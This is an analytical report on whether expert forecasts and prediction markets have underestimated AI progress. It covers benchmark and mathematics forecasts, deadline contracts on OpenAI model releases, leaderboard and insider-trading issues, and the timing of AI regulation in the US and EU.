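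A more basic objection is that such scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates he derived on METR's scale from general benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a task, while company researchers know their own projects and may finish the same work up to ten times faster. But OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

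The panel was forecasting METR's measure, not office work, so its forecasts were still too low despite Naam's figures. But those figures limit what we can conclude from the underestimates. If LEAP had asked how long a task AI could reliably complete inside a company, the same experts might have overestimated the answer.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

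AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the following year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

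Neither proof settles LEAP's question yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster explained the criteria. The Clay Institute must declare the problem solved, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. Five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the result probably could not have been produced without it.

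Under these criteria, a question can resolve No even after AI has solved the problems. LEAP also asked about 2027, and that question will resolve No because a proof first published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The superforecaster had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, which will earn him an excellent score even though AI solved two of the problems before that year began. He gave 40% for 2030. That question could still resolve Yes or No, since a delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture would end in 2033. The 2040 question is now very likely to resolve Yes.

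The condition about AI's contribution may also cause arguments. The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, the specialists could hardly say that a proof was impossible without AI.

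These conditions explain only some of the caution in the forecasts. Chances of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 imply even odds by around 2037. Even allowing several years for the official process, the typical expert expected a proof well after 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

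### Did forecasters learn from their mistakes?

Seeing fast progress was not enough to make forecasters more accurate. On FrontierMath, a later panel did worse than an earlier one despite having several more months of results, so the difference between the groups mattered more than the extra information. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest's respondents correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd told LEAP that he expected 32% by the end of 2026. That was already too low, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

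Profession doesn't seem to be the reason, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on their panel. AI Digest's respondents chose to enter a contest about AI test scores, while LEAP's organisers approached prominent people and asked them about topics ranging from electricity use to drug discovery. Close attention to the benchmarks could plausibly explain the better forecasts, but no study has tested this.

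There are signs of learning within groups. Superforecasters were far more sceptical than the experts in 2022 but no longer are. In spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, but nobody can check these ratings before 2040.

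Forecasters' updates have not kept up with progress in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, apparently after the Navier–Stokes proof, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was solved almost six weeks before that deadline.

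## Do contracts with a deadline overrate what AI companies will deliver?

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low, but many contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on more than ability. A contract on a new model pays only if the company finishes the model and releases it in time, often under a particular name. If any AI contracts are overpriced, those with deadlines are likely candidates, because a trader who is right about the technology can still lose if the company misses the deadline or uses another name.

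### Ability is only one of the conditions

Suppose a trader is 95% sure that a company will have a good enough model by the deadline. If it does, she sees a 70% chance that the company will release it in time, and a 90% chance that a model released in time will have the name specified in the contract. She should pay at most 60 cents for Yes (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90). If she considers only the technology and pays 95 cents, she overpays by 35 cents even though she hasn't overrated the technology.

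A model's ability can delay its release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 (codenamed Astra). According to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A trader who correctly predicted the model's strength and bought Yes on an August release for that reason would have lost.

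*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026) reported the announcement on 3 September, when customers could not yet use the model. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that OpenAI began giving access to customers on its more expensive plans the next day. Polymarket's rules, reproduced in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, require public access and exclude closed trials, so the later date counts.

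Contracts on announcements of AGI depend even more on what a company chooses to say. At the GPT-6 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But the company itself did not call the model AGI (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026. The year has less than four weeks left, and for a Yes, OpenAI would have to change its official position but would not need a better model.

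### One Olympiad, two results

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The model was experimental and unreleased, and was not the upcoming GPT-5, according to *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Superforecasters had given such a result only a 2.3% chance in 2022, but traders largely expected it by the time of the contest. Before the contest, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 82%, and its *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had strict rules on time limits and reporting, stood at 69%. Afterwards, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?* resolved Yes for mathematics.

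In Polymarket's contract on Olympiad gold in 2025, by contrast, the last trades listed by Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. The contract drew $1 million from 929 traders. Its rules required at least one of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize, so a gold-standard score by a company's private model was not enough.

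Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, anticipated this problem in 2022, when he and the researcher Paul Christiano were agreeing on forecasts. Manifold quotes him complaining about the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open source before the contest began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could produce a No even if the ability existed, and he gave his forecast, more than 16%, for the ability alone. Buyers of Yes would appear to have overrated AI in a study that scored only the Polymarket contract, but to have been right in one that scored only Manifold's.

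Polymarket kept the same two sources for its 2026 contract. According to Struct, Yes was trading at 82 cents in June 2026, though only 99 people had traded, for about $6,000 in total. If the exchange applies the rules as strictly as the 2025 price implied, Yes pays out only if an eligible entry wins, which is much harder to predict than whether some AI can solve the problems.

When the rules are unclear, traders also have to predict how someone else will interpret them. On Kalshi, a staff member decides. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and the losing side forfeits money to the winning side. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that this rewards honest voting, because the true answer is the one voters most expect each other to choose. It describes a single case in which the vote itself failed, over a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine. Unclear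 wording seems to be a bigger risk for AI contracts than the voting process.

A similar argument may arise this month over a question about mathematics. On 26 June 2026, AI Digest listed a 23% chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to the Hindustan Times, but the question will still resolve No if it requires the Clay Institute to accept the proof.

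### Ten contracts and their results

The table below contains ten contracts, selected because each concerns a numbered OpenAI flagship model or Olympiad gold in 2025, and has a clear result and a recorded price from about a week or more before its deadline. If a contract has several recorded prices, the table uses the one closest to a month before the deadline. The results are based on the contract rules and release dates.

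| Contract | Platform | Price | Time before deadline | Trading, where known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 by 31 July 2025 | Manifold | 19% | 3–6 weeks | 7,700 mana in total | No |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | Polymarket | 64% | 1 week | | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 April 2026 | Polymarket | 89% | 1–2 weeks | | Yes |
| GPT-6 by 30 June 2026 | Polymarket | 11% | 4–8 weeks | $150,000 in total | No |
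| GPT-6 by 21 August 2026 | Polymarket | 2% | About 1 week | $2,900 in a day | No |
| GPT-6 by 31 August 2026 | Polymarket | 11% | About 2 weeks | $3,900 in a day | No |
| GPT-6 by 15 September 2026 | Polymarket | 21% | About 1 month | $11 in a day | Yes |
| GPT-6 by 30 September 2026 | Polymarket | 43% | About 6 weeks | $7,800 in a day | Yes |
| GPT-6 by 31 December 2026 | Polymarket | 84% | 4–5 months | $287 in a day | Yes |
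| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 82% | Over 5 months | | Yes |

The GPT-5 price comes from Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), and the GPT-5.5 prices come from Miller's *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (2026). For GPT-6, the June price comes from BetaPoly's *GPT-6 released by…?*, the price for 15 September from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*, and the rest from Orrery's overview.

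The prices of the ten contracts add up to about 4.3 expected Yes results, and there were six. This is very weak evidence against the claim that contracts with a deadline overrate what AI companies will deliver, because the ten contracts depend on only three releases and one contest. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 on 1 October instead of 4 September, two of the results would have changed to No, leaving four Yes results, slightly fewer than expected.

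The selection also favours Yes. Both GPT-5.5 prices come from a news story about a leak, which nobody would have written if the release had seemed far off. Some prices reflect very little trading. Only $10.64 had changed hands in the previous day on the contract for 15 September. This hand-collected set can illustrate how deadline contracts work, but it isn't enough to establish whether they are overpriced.

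### Eleven deadlines for one release

Polymarket listed at least eleven deadlines for the release of GPT-6, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. OpenAI missed the first eight: the end of December, March, June and July, and then 7, 14, 21 and 31 August. It met the other three. All eleven results depend on a single release date, so eight misses out of eleven is not a measure of how often OpenAI disappoints traders.

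The prices are from about the middle of August 2026. Each is the chance traders gave to a release by a deadline, so subtracting the previous deadline's price gives the chance they gave to a release between the two deadlines.

| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 2% | 2% |
| 31 August | 11% | 9% |
| 15 September | 21% | 10% |
| 30 September | 43% | 22% |
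| 31 December | 84% | 41% |
| Later | | 16% |

Traders had given only a 10% chance to the period that included the actual date, 4 September. The price reaches 50% for a deadline between the end of September and the end of December. If the chance was spread evenly over those three months, traders' median date was about 16 October, six weeks after the actual date.

The same calculation gives very different answers in spring. On 25 April, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?* was at 31% and its *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* was at 57%. Spreading the 26-point difference evenly from July to September gives a median date of about 5 September, one day after the release. A week earlier the prices were 44% and 77.5%, which puts the median in mid-July, about seven weeks too early. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which probably persuaded traders that GPT-6 was further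 away.

Traders' forecasts were too early on 18 April, almost exactly right on 25 April and too late in mid-August. The mid-August result also depended on the exact day, because the price for 30 September had fallen 13.5 points in the previous 24 hours. A study using prices from a single date could have reached any of these three conclusions.

Traders in related contracts were more confident in August. On the 19th, 商傳媒 reported Polymarket odds of 59% for a release of "Astra" by 15 September and 72% by the end of that month. On Myriad, a smaller exchange, traders gave about a 39% chance to a release between 31 August and 6 September, the week it was released. Traders may have been less confident in the GPT-6 contracts because of news in the intervening days, or because a model sold as something like GPT-5.7 would not have counted as GPT-6.

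### Why a run of misses proves little

If a company has a one-in-four chance of releasing its next model in any given month, and traders know this, then at the start of each month they will price a contract on a release by the end of that month at 25 cents. On average, three contracts will resolve No before one resolves Yes, and nearly a third of the time at least four will. A person who buys one contract every month until the release spends $1 on average and gets $1 back. The prices are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who remembers only the results will think that traders kept expecting a release that didn't come.

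Contracts priced on the same day are even easier to misread, because their results are linked. Suppose traders price five successive deadlines for one release at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If the company misses the last deadline, it has missed them all, so if the prices are right, there is a 50% chance that all five contracts resolve No. Treating the contracts as independent would put that chance at only 15%, and five No results would then look like some evidence that the prices were too high.

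GPT-5 had a similar history. According to Orrery, contracts on a release in the third quarter of 2024, in the fourth quarter, and by 31 May 2025 all resolved No. Contracts for 31 July 2025 also resolved No, and by then Polymarket traders had put $2 million into that deadline. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, a week after the last deadline. Without the early prices, these four misses don't show whether traders had expected too much.

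A better method is to count each release once, using all the deadline prices on a fixed date, such as 90 days after the previous model's launch, to work out how much probability traders had put on dates before the actual release date. For GPT-6 that figure is about 50% using the prices of 25 April, and between 11% and 21% using those from mid-August. Prieto applied the same method to Metaculus forecasts of benchmark scores. If traders expect models too soon, most of the figures will be above 50%, but three flagship releases are far too few to tell.

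### Contracts on who leads a ranking

Many of the largest AI contracts pay out based on which company tops a ranking on a certain date. By 14 August 2026, traders had put $8.72 million into Kalshi's contracts on the best AI at the end of the year, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude stood at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%.

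These ranking contracts can't show whether traders overrate AI in general, because one company always wins. If there are eight companies and their prices add up to a dollar, the average price is 12.5 cents, which matches the one in eight contracts that pays out, however fast AI has progressed. Traders can overrate Google only by underrating another company. Mixing ranking contracts with release-date contracts in an analysis will therefore make any overall bias towards Yes or No look smaller.

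Small differences in the rules can also change the winner. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* describes a 2025 Polymarket contract settled by LMArena's ranking at noon on 31 October, with style control switched off. Style control reduces how much a model's score gains from features such as the length and formatting of its answers. The contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* uses the same ranking with style control switched on. One company could therefore have the "best" model and another the "top" model on the same day. If two companies tie, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins, which favours Anthropic over Google and Google over OpenAI. On Manifold's version for the end of 2025, tied companies share the win.

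Traders seem to allow for how quickly the lead can change. On 3 January 2025, they gave Google an 83% chance of leading at the end of that month (Mousterou, 2025). A few days later, Polymarket traders gave Google only a 36% chance of leading at the end of the year, and OpenAI 33% (Manifold, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena*, 2025).

### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees of an AI company may know a release date that everyone else has to guess. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The Information reported that bets on that release had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

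OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that also describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, some on the release date of GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. People usually look for suspicious accounts after a bet has paid off, so such lists probably include some lucky outsiders. The firing is firmer evidence of insider trading, although OpenAI did not disclose which contracts the employee traded.

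Inside knowledge is most valuable on contracts that name an exact day. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* shows that traders put $2 million into one Polymarket contract on whether GPT-5 would come out on 7 August 2025. Days earlier, the price of a contract on its release by 10 August had risen to 75%. *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes the rise to hints from OpenAI's chief executive and leaks to the press, and mentions speculation that insiders were behind large purchases by new accounts.

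Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want an accurate forecast. That is plausible for the last few days before a release, when an insider's purchase moves the price towards the truth. Insider trading does little to improve a price set months earlier, before the company has chosen a date. Small order books also make it hard to tell an informed purchase from a mistaken one. In April 2026, the GPT-6 contract with a June deadline had less than $5,000 in visible orders, so a modest bet by anyone could have moved the price.

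Leaks can make traders look like better forecasters than they are. A week before GPT-5.5 came out, the contract for 23 April was priced at 64%. After a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the price rose to 93%, and the model launched that same day (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). The squared error fell from 0.13 at the earlier price to 0.005 at the later one because of the leak, not because traders better understood how fast OpenAI was progressing.

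## Do forecasts of AI regulation put it too early or too late?

No published study has compared crowd or market forecasts of AI regulation with what governments later did. Such a study could use Metaculus's "Regulation of AI" series, which launched in August 2023 and focused on what the United States could do in the near term, but the series has no published calibration figures.

The nearest thing to a scored collection of AI regulation forecasts tests language models instead of people. For *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,233 laws, rules and proposals on AI and asked models to predict, among other things, which ones governments adopted. Adoption was closely tied to where a measure came from, so they report every score beside a baseline that accounts for jurisdiction. Human forecasts have the same problem, because a set of questions dominated by one legislature mostly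 tests whether forecasters know that legislature's habits.

### Twelve forecasts and their results

The evidence has to come from individual questions, and the table contains twelve that each have a recorded forecast and a clear result. They come from Manifold, Metaculus, Good Judgment Open (a public forecasting site) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (a crowd run by RAND). Some forecasts were recorded closer to the deadline than others, so they are not strictly comparable.

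| Question | Platform | Chance of Yes | Time before deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament passes rules on AI, including personhood | Metaculus | 25% | Final forecast | Yes |
| European Parliament agrees its negotiating position on the AI Act before 16 June 2023 | Metaculus | 62% | Under 2 weeks | Yes |
| EU announces a new agency to oversee the AI Act before 2025 | Manifold | 32% | 3–4 months | Yes |
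| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 16% | Final forecast | No |
| California's SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | 26% | About 10 days | No |
| New York has an AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 24% | About 6 months | Yes |
| US creates a federal agency to regulate AI by the end of 2024 | Manifold | 13% | 1–2 months | No |
| Congress passes a major AI bill by 10 January 2025 | Manifold | 14% | About 2 months | No |
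| US outlaws the release of dangerous models by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 43% | About 13 months | No |
| US safety requirements for AI models in force before 2026 | Manifold | 34% | 8–9 months | No |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 4% | 8 months | No |
| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 | Metaculus | 5% | 3–4 months | No |

The European figures come from Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*, Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, and Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023). Three of the American figures come from a list of related markets on Manifold in November 2024.

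The forecasts for the twelve questions add up to about three expected Yes results, and there were four. But six of the questions concern federal action in the United States, and their outcomes all depended on the same two uneventful years. Treating each of those years as one question, with the average of its forecasts, leaves eight questions and 2.2 expected Yes results, compared with four actual ones. If the forecasts were calibrated, four or more Yes results would occur about 14% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that forecasts on governance questions are too low.

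The results differ more between finished laws and the steps that lead up to them. The first three questions in the table are about a parliamentary vote, a negotiating position and the announcement of a European agency. The forecasts implied 1.2 Yes results, and all three questions resolved Yes. The other nine are about finished laws or binding rules. The forecasts implied 1.8 Yes results for these, and only the New York question resolved Yes. Forecasters may underestimate how readily institutions take a first step and overestimate how often they finish. But such a pattern is easy to find once the results are known, and the market on the European agency had five traders and a volume of 75 mana.

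On two Metaculus questions, forecasters predicted a date instead, and both laws came earlier than the crowd's median. On Metaculus' *When will the first law concerning artificial intelligence be passed* (2017), the median for the first American law was February 2022. The question resolved as 1 January 2021, when Congress enacted a defence bill containing the National AI Initiative Act, which mostly organises research. On Schoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021), the crowd's last median was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. This hardly tests foresight, because the European Parliament had already voted for the act in March, according to Bird & Bird's *The European Council adopts the EU AI Act* (2024).

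### One bill fails and the next one passes

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. After the legislature passed it, only Governor Gavin Newsom could stop it. In 2024 he vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills he received, according to CalMatters (2025). A forum post, *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, asked why forecasters put the risk so much higher, and suggested that his national ambitions might lead him to side with the technology industry.

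About ten days before the decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law without a signature. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* resolved No. A forecast based on his usual veto rate would have given the bill an 84% chance of becoming law, with a squared error of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the market's 26%. Traders had judged this bill on its own politics. Polymarket's real-money contract also drew $554,000 from 519 traders, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*.

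A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which he described as the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). A person who thought in 2024 that California would soon regulate the most advanced models was right, but would have lost money betting on the only bill available then. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest models. In June, the probability on Manifold of a New York AI safety bill in 2025 had been 24%.

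State legislatures consider so many AI bills that the outcome of a forecasting question depends largely on whether it is about one bill or any bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. A bill picked at random therefore had about a 12% chance of becoming law, while it was close to certain that some state would pass an AI law that year. Forecasters could overestimate the chances of most individual bills and still underestimate how many AI laws the states pass.

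### Congress in 2025

Larger crowds thought Congress was unlikely to pass substantive AI regulation in 2025, and it passed none. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd's probability was about 4% on 1 May and 1% at the close. On a similar question, Metaculus forecasters lowered their probability from 5% in September to 1% in October. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, which surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025, also concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

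Congress did pass one law that mentions AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It did not count for RAND's question, which required binding rules aimed specifically at AI systems, or for the contract in Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025), which was trading at 1 cent in December. Looser criteria would have made Congress appear to act sooner. RAND's criteria also ruled out executive orders, research funding and study committees, so the National AI Initiative Act, which apparently settled the Metaculus question from 2017, would probably have failed them.

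Manifold's traders expected much more regulation. In November 2024, traders in *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* gave a 43% chance that the United States would, by the end of 2025, make it illegal to release models with dangerous capabilities. The probability later fell to 15%, and the market resolved No. In April 2025, traders in *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 34% chance of binding safety requirements before 2026. Only four people had traded in that market, and its probabilities were inconsistent, with 69% for a law before 2029 but 66% for one before 2030.

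These two markets suggest instead that rules arrive later than forecasters expect. But they are among the most thinly traded in the table, and the RAND and Metaculus crowds did not make the same error. Wishful thinking might explain their error, since people who bet on AI safety laws often want them. But at least some supporters of regulation can distinguish what they want from what they expect. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy and found that they considered the measures they strongly supported, such as citizen participation and international governance, the least likely.

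### Orders and voluntary commitments come first

A president can sign an executive order within weeks, while a bill needs majorities in both chambers of Congress. The dispute over state AI laws shows the difference in speed. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and Trump signed the bill three days later (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

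Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. About two months earlier, the State of AI Report had predicted an executive order banning state AI laws. The order came quickly but did not ban those laws, and the prediction had no probability attached, so nobody can score it.

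This kind of pressure can change the rules without a federal statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Federal Trade Commission has also asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

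None of this counts on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which requires a law. The market's probability of Yes was 38% in November 2025 and 24% in March 2026. No such law had passed by 29 November 2026. A trader who correctly expected a federal campaign against state AI laws and bought Yes at 38% will almost certainly lose the bet.

Voluntary agreements create the same gap. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* can resolve Yes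 only if a law or order imposes a new safety requirement on a private company, so a voluntary promise to hire an auditor does not count.

Some traders take these exclusions into account. In June 2026, a trading bot on Manifold bet against new federal regulation of the most powerful models when the market probability was about 35%. The bot estimated the chance at 15–18%, explaining that the rules excluded the most likely developments, starting with executive action. If many buyers don't read the rules, governance contracts with strict criteria will be overpriced even when governments act sooner than expected.

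### Dates that move after a law has passed

The European Union adopted its AI Act in May 2024, and most of it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams (Euronews, 2025). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

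Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of sixteen months. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The main reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that the technical standards companies needed to turn the law's requirements into working procedures were not ready. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* reports that the duty to label AI-generated content in a machine-readable form was delayed by only four months, to 2 December 2026.

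Other parts of the act stayed on schedule. ComplexDiscovery reported that the act's general application date was still 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, would also gain full enforcement powers. A question on whether the high-risk rules would apply by that date would have resolved No, but one on whether the AI Office would have its powers by then would have resolved Yes.

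The postponement is the clearest case of AI regulation arriving late. Whether it shows a forecasting error depends on what forecasters expected before November 2025, when the Commission made its plan public. A forecaster who had given a delay an 80% chance in 2024, for example, would have predicted it well.

The result of a forecasting question can depend closely on which stage of a law's passage it covers. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, slightly ahead of the Metaculus median, but a Good Judgment Open question on whether the act would appear in the EU's Official Journal before 25 May resolved No.

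### Why prices fall as a deadline approaches

Forecasts of federal action in 2026 have mostly drifted down. The probability of a safety statute or order was 37% in January and 26% in May on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*. In July the 820 forecasters on Metaculus put it at 21%. Forecasters seem to have expected too much at first and slowly corrected their estimates.

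But a calibrated forecast would have fallen in much the same way. Suppose the chance of a qualifying law or order is 37% for the whole year, and is the same each month until one arrives. If nothing happens, the chance of one arriving by the end of the year drops to about 25% by mid-May and 19% by mid-July. The actual forecasts were within two points of those figures. The fall therefore reflects little more than the passing of time, and doesn't show whether 37% was too high at the start.

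Other forecasts have fallen faster than a constant monthly chance would imply. At the end of July 2025, the RAND crowd gave a 56% chance of new US export controls on AI chips, computing or models that year. By early December its forecast was 10%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. With a constant monthly chance, the forecast would have fallen only to about 14%. A little discouraging news could explain this small difference.

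### Kalshi's contract on AI legislation

Kalshi has a contract that pays if a bill regulating AI becomes law by 1 January 2027. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, the bill must restrict products that use large language models, for example by limiting how companies train them or barring some uses. Solflare listed the price at 32 cents in mid-March 2026. It was about 20 cents in April, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* listed it at 17 cents on 3 June. The passing of time alone would have lowered the price from 32 cents to about 25 by then.

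If governance contracts are underpriced, the true chance in April was above 20%. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found a recalibration slope of 1.73 for Kalshi's political contracts with more than a month to run. Applying that slope lowers a price of 20 cents, or odds of 1 to 4, to odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8%. The same correction lowers the 17 cents in June to 6%.

A Polymarket contract gives some support to the lower figure. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed the contract at 9 cents on the same day in June, with $99,000 of trading compared with $7,100 on Kalshi's. The two contracts list different provisions, so their prices need not match. But correcting each price with its own exchange's slope for distant political contracts gives 8% for Polymarket and 6% for Kalshi.

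The correction is uncertain because it depends on which past contracts the slope comes from. The table shows the April price corrected with five slopes from the same study.

| Contracts used to estimate the slope | Slope | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi politics, over a month before resolution | 1.73 | 8% |
| The same, without extra weight for large trades (approximate) | 1.40 | 13% |
| Polymarket politics, over a month before resolution | 1.08 | 18% |
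| Trump administration, highest slope | 1.64 | 9% |
| Trump administration, lowest slope | 0.54 | 32% |

Contracts on the Trump administration are the closest in subject to AI legislation, and they are consistent with a probability anywhere from 9% to 32%. At the lowest slope, the contract would be underpriced.

Lessons from elections may not apply to bills. Much of the money in political markets goes into elections, where supporters of each candidate bet against each other and may keep the price near 50%. Few people feel as strongly about limits on training data as they do about candidates. On one day in June, $31 was traded in Kalshi's legislation contract, so its price may reflect the opinion of one or two traders.

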